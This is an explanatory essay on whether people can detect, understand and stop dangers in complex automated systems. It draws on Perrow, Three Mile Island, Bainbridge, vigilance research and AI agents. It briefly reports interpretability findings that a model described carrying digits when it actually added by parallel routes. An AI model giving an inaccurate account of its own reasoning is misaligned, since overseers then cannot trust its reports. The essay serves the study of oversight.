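# Human Oversight of Complex Automated Systems: Whether People Can Notice, Understand and Stop New Dangers

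## What does human oversight require, and why might complexity defeat it?

Human oversight means that a person watches an automated system and can correct, override or stop it. Factories, hospitals, airlines and software companies rely on it, and European Union law requires it for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Suppose a company runs a fleet of driverless cars and employs one supervisor to watch them from a control room. After months without problems, a software update changes how the cars behave at one kind of junction. Although formally in charge, the supervisor may miss the change, notice it without understanding what it means, or understand it a few seconds after a car has entered the junction.

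This situation may become more common as systems grow more complex. When a system has more parts, runs faster and behaves in ways its makers did not work out in advance, a supervisor has more to watch and less chance of understanding it. At some point the people nominally in charge may depend on the system to correct itself, because they do not know that a new danger exists or cannot step in when it appears.

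### Forms of oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as "the supervision of a system by at least one natural person", typically someone with authority to influence the system's behaviour or its effects. That person might intervene while the system runs, reverse a faulty decision or adjust the system's settings. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "oversight" more narrowly, mainly for governance and review after the event, and reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's operation. They add that oversight meant to prevent harm requires some means of control. Sterz and colleagues' broader definition suits the question of whether a person can change the outcome.

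People exercise oversight in roughly three ways, and the differences matter mostly because of time.

A person can approve each action before it happens, an arrangement that engineers call a human in the loop. The system proposes an action and waits, which gives the person time to think but limits the whole process to the person's pace. Approval may also become a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person is there to tick a box, while nothing in the design enables or respects that person's judgment.

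A person can instead supervise with a veto, often called being "on the loop". The system acts without waiting for approval, and the supervisor must notice trouble and intervene before the damage is done. This works only for systems slow enough to follow. Manheim and Homewood point out that nobody could supervise a car engine's fuel injection this way. For such devices, engineers work out every relevant condition beforehand and build in strict limits.

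A person can also review what the system did afterwards, by auditing logs, hearing appeals against automated decisions or collecting accident reports. Review comes too late to prevent the harm being reviewed, though it may repair some of the damage or prevent a repetition. It also depends on the reviewer being able to recognise a failure in the record. Manheim and Homewood point out that a further review may catch something a reviewer overlooked, but will not help if the reviewers lack the understanding to recognise that type of failure.

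Real systems combine these forms. For example, airline pilots may use automatic flight guidance only within fixed limits on altitude, speed and weather, and they supervise it while it is in use.

### Five steps and a deadline

To prevent a harm, someone has to detect a sign of trouble, understand what it means, decide what to do and carry out the decision. The action then has to take effect, which can be slow even when the earlier steps are quick. For example, a valve takes time to close and a heavy vehicle takes time to stop.

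All of this has to fit inside the intervention window, the time between the first detectable sign of a danger and the point where nobody can prevent the harm any longer. The condition is simple to write down:

time to detect + understand + decide + act + take effect < intervention window

Suppose an alarm in a chemical plant reaches the operator 10 seconds after the first sign of trouble. The operator needs 40 seconds to work out what is wrong, 10 to choose a response and 5 to press the right control, and the valve then takes 30 seconds to close. The total of 95 seconds is fast enough if the valve must close within two minutes, but too slow if it must close within 90 seconds, even though the operator made no mistake. A better-placed button could save at most 5 seconds, while a display that made the fault obvious could save far more by shortening the diagnosis.

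This is a way of organising evidence, not a law. The steps overlap, and people go back and forth between them. A supervisor may stop a machine first and work out what happened later. That removes most of the time needed for understanding before the stop, but it requires a stop that causes little enough disruption to use on suspicion. The window is often unknown until afterwards, especially for a danger that nobody has met before. It starts at the first detectable sign, and what people can detect depends on which instruments were installed.

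The idea that oversight has a deadline also appears outside this scheme. In debates over autonomous weapons, diplomats and campaigners have used the phrase "meaningful human control" since about 2013. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition, but one definition they cite is based on people's ability to make informed choices about a system in time to get a desired result or reduce harm.

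### What the person in charge needs

The five steps describe what has to happen. Sterz and colleagues describe what has to be true of the person, and list four conditions.

The first condition is causal power, which means the person must be able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The power needed depends on the job. Somebody working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a university admissions officer may only need the ability to disregard a program's recommendation. The condition fails if the stop button does not work, or if it works but the organisation by default disregards what the person does. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective options "pseudo-options", and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line.

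The second condition is epistemic access, meaning sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what the risks are, what means of intervening exist and what each would lead to. An engineer who must approve an AI model's change to an old and complicated program may have full authority to refuse it but lack this knowledge. Manheim and Homewood use AI-written code as their example of a system that people cannot usefully oversee in real time, because even the developers of a complex program often do not understand what a change to it will do. Engineers can test the change, or sometimes prove that it has certain properties, but they learn little from watching the code as it appears.

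The third condition is self-control, the ability to pay attention and to follow through on a decision. Sterz and colleagues describe a supervisor of driverless vehicles whose work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The fault in that case is in the design of the job. The fourth condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the person must want to reduce the risk. Someone who oversees a hiring program for fairness but is also responsible for the quality of the recruits has a reason to let some unfairness pass.

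Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together are sufficient for moral responsibility, and that effective oversight therefore equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, the supervisor with the dead button was never morally responsible for preventing an accident, even if the organisation named that person as the one in charge and blames them afterwards.

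Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep the conditions loose. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much of it a given setting requires, so their list is more useful for identifying missing oversight than for certifying that oversight is adequate. They also connect effectiveness to time. A supervisor who has only a few seconds to respond to a warning may never reach sufficient knowledge, and one who can override the system only for a split second has no practical power to do so. A person might therefore meet all four conditions in normal operation but lose two of them in an emergency, when they are needed.

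### Known hazards and emerging risks

How much a supervisor must do inside the window depends heavily on whether anyone has met the danger before. People understand the causes and frequency of a known hazard well enough to plan for it. One example is an overdose from a hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein. Manufacturers set dose ranges and flow rates to guard against it. An emerging risk is new or not yet understood, so no tested response exists.

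When a hazard is known, people have already done much of the work of understanding it and deciding how to respond. Engineers have named the alarm, somebody has written the checklist, and the operator has practised it. An operator facing an emerging risk must do that work from the beginning, while the danger develops.

Manheim and Homewood trace the difference to a basic result of control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback. Under this result, a system can be controlled only if it is known and returns enough information about its state. They conclude that if the context changes, or if nobody has set bounds on what the system may do, designing controls to limit its failures "will be impossible". That seems too strong as a general statement, since an operator can still impose crude limits, such as cutting a program off from the internet. But such limits are not tailored to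 the particular danger, and they may be so disruptive that people hesitate to use them.

Liu and Xu describe a related problem in older automation, which follows preset rules. When circumstances fall outside those rules, the machine cannot handle them without human judgment. Designers thus keep a person in the system largely for the cases they did not foresee, which are also the cases where the person has the least guidance. People who mostly watch also tend to lose awareness and skill, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

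The line between the two kinds of danger moves. Experience turns emerging risks into known hazards, and a danger can be well known to a manufacturer while the operator has never heard of it. So it helps to keep apart three ways in which oversight can fail, which the driverless fleet illustrates:

- The supervisor is not informed. Another city has already reported trouble at similar junctions, and the report has not arrived.
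- The supervisor does not understand. The screen shows cars braking oddly, and nothing in the display or in the supervisor's training reveals why.
- The supervisor cannot act. The cause is clear, but the command to stop reaches the cars too late, or there is no such command.

Failures to notice, understand and stop a danger need different remedies. More data will not help people who cannot interpret what is already on the screen, and even a better explanation will not help if their controls do not work.

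### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

A similar distinction appears in one of the earliest statements of the worry, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He gave the paper as a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May. The paper argues against the common belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them and must therefore always remain open to human correction.

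Wiener thought machines could escape human control without being cleverer than people, because they already worked faster over a limited range of tasks. He granted that people could in principle eventually understand any machine they built, but they might do so long after it had finished its task, when even correct criticism would be useless. He argued that human control requires understanding of the machine to keep pace with its performance, and he compared the alternative to a driver who reacts to the sight of a wall after the car has hit it.

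Learning made the problem worse. Wiener pointed to checkers programs that improved by reviewing past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He thought that with such methods, designers and operators no longer effectively understood many of the steps by which the machine reached its conclusions. They would then struggle to foresee unwanted results in time to intervene.

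Wiener used two medical conditions to illustrate the difference between lacking power and lacking information. A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but falls because he gets no reliable signals about the position of his body. People who supervise a fast machine may be like the second patient: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." Wiener thought slower processes could be dangerous for the same reason. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

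He concluded that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, they should be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Samuel had written the best-known learning checkers program, so Wiener was drawing his lesson partly from Samuel's own work. According to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from an occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. The wording in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* names Wiener directly, with the phrase "Wiener to the contrary".

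Samuel had a good case about where a machine's behaviour comes from, but his claim does not answer the argument about time. A program can follow its instructions exactly and still produce results that its author never worked out. The bottle factory, for example, does precisely what its owner told it to do. Someone could accept the whole passage and still not know when to turn the machine off. Samuel does usefully insist that responsibility stays with people, who choose the instructions and decide whether to run them.

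Neither Wiener nor Samuel conceded. When U.S. News & World Report (1964) asked Wiener whether a possible new kind of computer memory, built from genes, should frighten people, he replied that it should if people applied it without understanding. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears "largely unjustified", since computers had done a great deal of good. In a draft of the same comments, Samuel (1981) complained that people who shared Wiener's outlook were blaming the computer for human failings. Two decades without the disasters that Wiener feared are some evidence for Samuel's view. But most computers of those decades ran fixed programs under close human direction, so their record provides little evidence about machines that learn and act on their own. Samuel also acknowledged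 in the draft that recent advances in computing would have made Wiener more worried.

AI agents are the machines that now best fit Wiener's description. They are AI models that use tools to carry out many steps, such as running programs or sending messages, with little or no human direction between the steps. An agent can complete a long series of actions before a supervisor has followed the first few, and some of those actions change systems that other people depend on. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) present their extreme scenarios as possibilities and not forecasts, but they note that even systems that do not surpass people in every field raise the problem of control once organisations deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to important decisions.

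## Why do complex systems produce dangers that nobody foresaw?

Wiener worried most about machines that learn, but machines that don't learn can also surprise the people who built them. Ordinary industrial plants do this even though engineers designed every part and know its purpose. The best-known explanation comes from Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who wrote a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and expanded it into a 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*. Perrow thought that in some systems serious accidents follow from the way the parts fit together, and that better operators or managers could not prevent all of them.

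### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The theory rests on two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. Perrow contrasts this with linear systems, whose parts affect one another in a familiar and visible order. Tight coupling means that processes follow one another quickly with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can contain it. Loosely coupled systems give people time to pause, find a substitute or improvise.

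Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, defines a normal accident as one that happens even though everyone is trying hard to be safe. Two or more failures interact unexpectedly because the system is complex, and the result cascades because the system is tightly coupled. Such accidents are "normal" in the sense that, given how the system is built, they should be expected sooner or later, though not necessarily often.

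A system can have either property without the other. According to a summary of the book *Normal Accidents* on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, many healthcare organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. Perrow arranged the two properties in a grid, and the table gives one example for each cell.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
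|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | Assembly-line manufacturing | Dams |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear power plants |

Systems differ in how easy they are to understand and in how much time people have to respond when something goes wrong. A worker on an assembly line can see where the line has stopped, and the goods can wait during the repair. A dam is also fairly easy to understand, but nobody can postpone a flood. In a university, departments, funders and students interact in many unexpected ways, but most of the resulting problems can wait until the next week. A nuclear plant can surprise its operators and also leave them little time to respond.

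Perrow saw a dilemma in managing systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Because they are complex, the people nearest the trouble need freedom to investigate, as no rulebook covers what they are seeing. But tight coupling leaves no time to experiment, and one person's improvisation may upset something elsewhere, so central control is also needed to have everyone carry out a planned response at once. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both well. He concluded that society should abandon some systems with the potential for catastrophe, including existing nuclear power plants.

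### Why testing the parts is not enough

Designers miss interactions partly because there are so many combinations of components to test. Suppose a machine has 100 components, and engineers test each one separately. If any two might interfere with each other, there are also 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to test. For groups of three, the number is 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700. At one minute per test, the single components take less than two hours, the pairs about three and a half days, and the triples about 112 days of continuous work. Doubling the number of components multiplies the number of triples by roughly eight. These figures assume one test per combination, but each combination may need several, because parts may behave differently when they are hot, worn or wet.

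The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows how testing components separately can miss a danger. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes how the landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected these signals, but the software shut off the engines too early because its programmers had understood such signals to mean that the craft had landed. The legs and the software both met their specifications. The fault lay in how they interacted, so tests of either one alone could have missed it.

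Counting every possible pair of components overstates the problem, because most parts of a real machine never affect one another. If each of the 100 components interacts with only four others, there are 200 pairs to check instead of 4,950. Designers can also limit interactions deliberately. Perrow favoured modular designs, which divide a system into units that engineers can test independently and whose failures stay inside the unit. If the 100 components form ten modules of ten, there are 450 pairs inside the modules and 45 pairs of modules, or 495 in all, a tenth of the original number.

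Engineers can count only the connections they know about. For example, two pipes with unrelated functions may run through the same room, where a leak from one can damage the other's controls. A diagram of the plant's functions would not show that connection. Dividing a system into modules helps only to the extent that the modules do not affect each other in unplanned ways.

Safeguards can add to the problem because each one is another component. Adding one part to a system of 100 creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new triples, and one of these combinations may be harmful. In 1966, part of the core melted at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, trace the accident to a piece of zirconium that the builders had installed as an extra safety feature. It broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

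A backup can also make people overconfident. Two rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and Leveson and colleagues point out that having the second ring as a backup helped persuade NASA that the fatal cold-weather launch in 1986 would be safe. They add that the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second. (When one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards, it is called common-cause failure.) The number of safeguards is therefore a poor measure of safety, though this doesn't mean that safeguards usually do more harm than good.

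### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island's second unit heated water under high pressure in a closed loop. That water passed its heat to a second loop, where the heat made steam for the turbine. The first loop had to stay full, because its water also cooled the radioactive core. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept the pressure steady. A relief valve on the tank opened when the pressure rose too high.

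Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying the second loop stopped, probably because water had leaked into the compressed-air system that worked some of the plant's valves. Diagrams leave out this kind of interaction. Such leaks had happened at least twice before.

The water in the first loop had nothing to carry its heat away, so it grew hotter and its pressure rose. The relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down, which ended the nuclear chain reaction. But the radioactive material in the core still gave off about 6 percent as much heat as before, enough to destroy the core if the cooling failed.

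Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the power that opened the valve had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. The light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Cooling water kept escaping for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

Meanwhile about 100 alarms went off within a few minutes. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later told the presidential commission investigating the accident, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) add in *Bring Buttons Back* that the printer produced status messages one line at a time, too slowly for decisions in an emergency. Two closed valves, an unrelated fault, were also blocking the backup water supply to the second loop, and a maintenance tag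 covered one of the lights that would have shown they were closed. Faust opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay did little damage, but the fault drew attention away from the leak.

About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the first loop. If the operators had left them running, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and the operators had been trained not to let that tank fill completely, because they would then struggle to control the pressure and might damage the system. Edward Frederick, another operator, therefore shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

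Frederick's decision was reasonable given what he believed. The operators had no instrument that measured the water level over the core. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, one had seemed unnecessary because the vessel around the core was always full in normal operation. The staff instead inferred the level from the pressuriser, where a high reading usually meant that the core had plenty of water. But with the relief valve open, the falling pressure let the water in the reactor boil. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the vessel and up into the pressuriser, so the reading was high even though the core was losing water.

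The operators did have evidence of the leak. The pressure was falling while the pressuriser filled, a pattern that George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, said he had never seen before. The recorded temperature of the pipe below the relief valve also reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But the pipe had already been at nearly 200°F for some time because of a slight leak, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening.

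At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. In one of two accounts he gave, Frederick said they did so because they could think of nothing else to try. By then the top of the core was above the water, and part of it later melted. Very little radiation escaped. The NRC puts the average extra dose for the roughly 2 million people nearby at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects. US regulators then tightened their rules on training and control-room instruments.

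The operators had a working valve that would have stopped the leak and over two hours to close it, but they didn't understand what was happening. This makes the accident a better example of interactive complexity than of tight coupling, although the early start of the emergency pumps did press them into a quick decision. Goedicke and colleagues propose controls that move by themselves to match the state of the system, so that a switch also shows that state. At Three Mile Island, such a switch would have helped if it had followed a sensor on the stuck valve, but it would have misled the operators, as the light did, if it had followed the command sent to that valve.

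Someone had probably foreseen the danger at Three Mile Island. Derivan, in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, describes an event in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, where he was the shift supervisor. It began in almost exactly the same way, and the relief valve stayed open there too. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer warned in a memo that operators might shut off the emergency water after the first stage of a leak (Dunn, 1978, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*), but the risk was still new to the people in the control room.

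Perrow uses the term "normal accident" more sparingly than many people who borrow it. He excludes Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 because he thinks management failures caused them, and complexity and coupling only made them worse. TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima, admitted in 2012 that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. At Three Mile Island, the people who needed the warning apparently never got it. Still, if many disasters were predicted by someone, unforeseeable accidents are rarer than the theory's reputation suggests.

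### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A more abstract argument about the limits of control comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics. His law of requisite variety relates the number of ways a system can be disturbed to the number of responses available to whoever controls it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives this form of it:

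V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Variety here means the number of distinct possibilities, measured on a logarithmic scale where each doubling adds one. V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) is the variety that remains in what the controller is trying to keep steady. K is buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances without a decision by the controller, such as a large tank that evens out an irregular flow of water.

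Suppose a machine can go wrong in eight ways, so V(D) is 3, and the operator has two responses, so V(R) is 1. Without buffering, V(E) is at least 2, so even a perfect operator will get four different results. The operator would need eight responses to get the same result every time, because the law assumes that a single response to two different disturbances produces two different results. Buffering worth 1 on the same scale would cut the four results to two.

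According to Principia Cybernetica Web, a controller can work with less variety than the disturbances it faces. The site rejects the often-quoted version of the law of requisite variety, which requires at least as much, because it leaves out buffering. Its example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet normally finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

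The law implies that a human supervisor with only a few controls cannot precisely correct a system that can go wrong in many ways, but the supervisor may still be able to keep it safe. Safety usually requires only that the result falls within an acceptable range, and one crude action may achieve that for hundreds of faults. Leveson and colleagues give the example of an aircraft carrier, where even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. The sailor does not need to know what is wrong, because an aircraft that climbs away over an empty sea is almost always safe.

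Moving a system to a safe state works only if it has one. Leveson and colleagues point out that, near a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. At Three Mile Island the automatic shutdown worked, but the core still needed cooling for hours afterwards.

The operators there also had the response they needed but did not know that they should use it. According to *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, a controller with many possible actions must also be able to choose the right one, and having more actions makes this choice harder. Ashby and Roger Conant argued similarly in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The operators' model of the reactor was good enough for normal operation, but it failed once the pressuriser no longer indicated how much water was in the core.

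### Organisations that seem to avoid accidents

Some researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran dangerous operations with very few disasters. Their cases included US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

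The organisational psychologist Karl Weick and two colleagues later identified the habits of mind that such organisations share. Their staff treat small anomalies as signs of larger problems and distrust simple explanations. They pay close attention to daily operations and practise recovering from errors. In an emergency, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

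This last habit directly addresses Perrow's dilemma. An organisation can follow its hierarchy on most days and let people on the spot decide in a crisis, and Weick thought that a strong shared culture would keep those local decisions consistent with one another. The researchers also considered redundancy useful. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches landing aircraft.

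Leveson and colleagues accept that these are good habits, but doubt that they explain the safety records. The original researchers chose organisations that were already safe, so they could not tell whether less safe ones had the same habits. More importantly, the systems were easier to control than they looked. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors that have limited contact with each other, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather with little consequence. La Porte and a colleague, Paula Consolini, themselves wrote that such organisations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the carriers and air traffic control support Perrow's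 theory, because he expected simple and loosely coupled systems to be safe.

Diablo Canyon fits this criticism less well, because nuclear plants belong in Perrow's most dangerous category. But serious nuclear accidents are rare at any plant, so one plant's good record is weak evidence either way.

Letting the people on the spot decide can also fail, as it did at Three Mile Island, where the operators had plenty of authority. Leveson and colleagues note that operators who ignored procedures have sometimes prevented accidents but have frequently caused them. Usually people can tell which only in hindsight. Operators' own judgment works if they have information about the whole system, or if the designers have separated the parts so that a mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

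Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tested the two theories in *The limits of safety*, a history of US nuclear weapons. The military had the discipline, money and backup systems that the reliability researchers recommend, and strong reasons to avoid an accident, so the reliability theory should hold there if it holds anywhere. Sagan used formerly classified archives to document a series of close calls, and found that political manoeuvring and cover-ups had limited what the military learned from them. He concluded that redundancy, discipline and learning by trial and error had not made the arsenal safe.

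One of his cases is the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland. The bomber was circling there as a second check on a radar station that watched for Soviet missiles. If it had crashed onto the station, that could have looked like the start of an attack, so an aircraft meant to make the warning system more reliable had added a new possible cause of false alarms.

Sagan's evidence shows that well-run organisations with many backups can come close to disaster without learning much from it, but it does not settle whether accidents are inevitable. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. As Leveson and colleagues observe, a long list of near misses can be read as proof of luck or as proof that the defences worked. Estimating how likely each near miss was to become a disaster would help to decide between these readings, but such estimates are largely guesswork.

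### Leveson's objection to the categories

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity and coupling make systems more dangerous, but object that he defined both too loosely to predict which industries will have accidents. His chart puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet their accident rates are very low. It puts manufacturing in the safest cell, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Mining is also low on the chart, but it has always been dangerous.

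One reason is that the chart leaves out the hazard. A bakery is safer than a refinery mainly because bread is not explosive, however complicated the bakery's processes are. Another is that Perrow rated whole industries, although designs within an industry differ. He classed space missions as tightly coupled, but Leveson and colleagues say that spacecraft designers use very conservative, loosely coupled designs. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have judged some systems to be complex partly because he knew that they had accidents. If so, the chart would restate the accident record it is supposed to explain.

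Overall accident rates are the wrong test of Perrow's theory, because it concerns accidents that arise from unexpected interactions, and most accidents in mines and factories have simpler causes, such as a falling roof or a broken machine. This is only a partial defence, because a proper test would require somebody to measure complexity and coupling in particular designs before any accident happened, and then to count only accidents caused by unexpected interactions. Perrow said that the scheme needed testing on new systems with more rigorous concepts.

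The disagreement matters most for deciding what to do about these dangers. Perrow argued that some technologies cannot be fixed because every safety measure adds complexity. Dulac and colleagues reply that this is true mainly of backups. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary functions, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug them in the wrong way. These measures often make a system simpler. Engineers can also limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing every possible cause. For example, they can put lifeboats on a ship without knowing all the ways it might sink.

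This seems to be the stronger position, but simple and loosely coupled designs tend to be less efficient, as Leveson and colleagues acknowledge, so companies under competitive pressure may not choose them. Accidents that engineers could have avoided may therefore still be likely.

### Why trained AI models are harder to inspect

These arguments all concern systems that people designed piece by piece. After Three Mile Island, investigators could consult the drawings, see what the panel light was connected to and recommend a better instrument. A trained AI model, by contrast, consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model's outputs score well. Engineers write the training program and choose the data and the scoring, but they do not write the rules that the finished model uses to turn a request into an answer, and no design document contains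 those rules.

Developers may publish a description of how they intend a model to behave, but this does not explain how the model works or show whether it will behave as intended in an unfamiliar situation. Correcting a model is also less predictable than repairing an industrial plant, because the same weights contribute to many behaviours and further training to correct one may change others.

Developers therefore rely heavily on testing, but the counting problem is worse here. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^10, or 10^40, possible ten-word sequences. Most are gibberish, much as most pairs of components in a machine never interact. But an engineer can often use a drawing of the machine to rule out whole groups of interactions, and a tester has no equivalent drawing of a trained model.

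Coupling depends on how people use the model. The same model is loosely coupled to the world if it drafts a letter that somebody reads before sending, and more tightly coupled if it runs as an AI agent that sends the letter, pays a bill and changes a database within a few seconds. Organisations can loosen the coupling even if they cannot make the model itself easier to understand.

Interpretability researchers try to recover the missing description by examining what happens inside a model. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method for tracing some of the internal steps between a question and an answer. In one example, the model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked it how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model's own explanation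 of what it did is therefore not reliable.

The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on short prompts, it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. The method is useful for studying a model before release or investigating an incident afterwards. But a supervisor with only a few minutes to intervene would need the explanation ready in advance, or a way to stop the system safely without one.

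## How well do people supervise a system that usually works?

The operators at Three Mile Island spent more than two hours with a plant that was plainly in trouble, but most supervisors of automated systems see nothing go wrong for months or years. Their job is to be ready for the day when something does. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War and have found that it is difficult for several reasons, some of which appear within half an hour and others only over years.

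### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It deals mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

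Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting by hand with few adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. The operator then has trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own handling. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves largely by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

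The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has no time to do this. Something is probably wrong with the process too, so the operator needs to be more skilled than usual.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. If a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, a person cannot check those decisions one by one. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic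 controls may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her paper is mostly reasoning, supported by scattered studies, and includes little about how large these effects are. Experiments give a better idea of their size.

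### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British aircrews spent hours watching radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more and more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a "clock" whose pointer moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double step, which the observer had to report. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book about tank crews, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Later researchers repeatedly confirmed the decline and usually found that it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

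When people watch for signals while very little is happening, their performance gets worse over time, but most observers still catch most signals. This decline is less drastic than Bainbridge claimed. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour in these conditions. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories in which observers detected roughly 67 to 85 percent of signals at first and about 50 to 75 percent by the end. Because observers miss some signals even at the start of a shift, a system that depends on one person noticing one signal would be unsafe from the beginning.

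Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates a drop in sensitivity from a stricter criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well an observer can tell signals from non-signals. It is the difference between the average impressions made by signals and non-signals, divided by their standard deviation. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the observer reports it. Suppose a radar operator at first reports 9 of 10 real signals and 10 of 100 harmless flickers, and an hour later reports 7 of 10 signals and 2 of 100 flickers. Because d′ is about 2.6 both times, the operator is missing more signals only from having become more reluctant to report anything.

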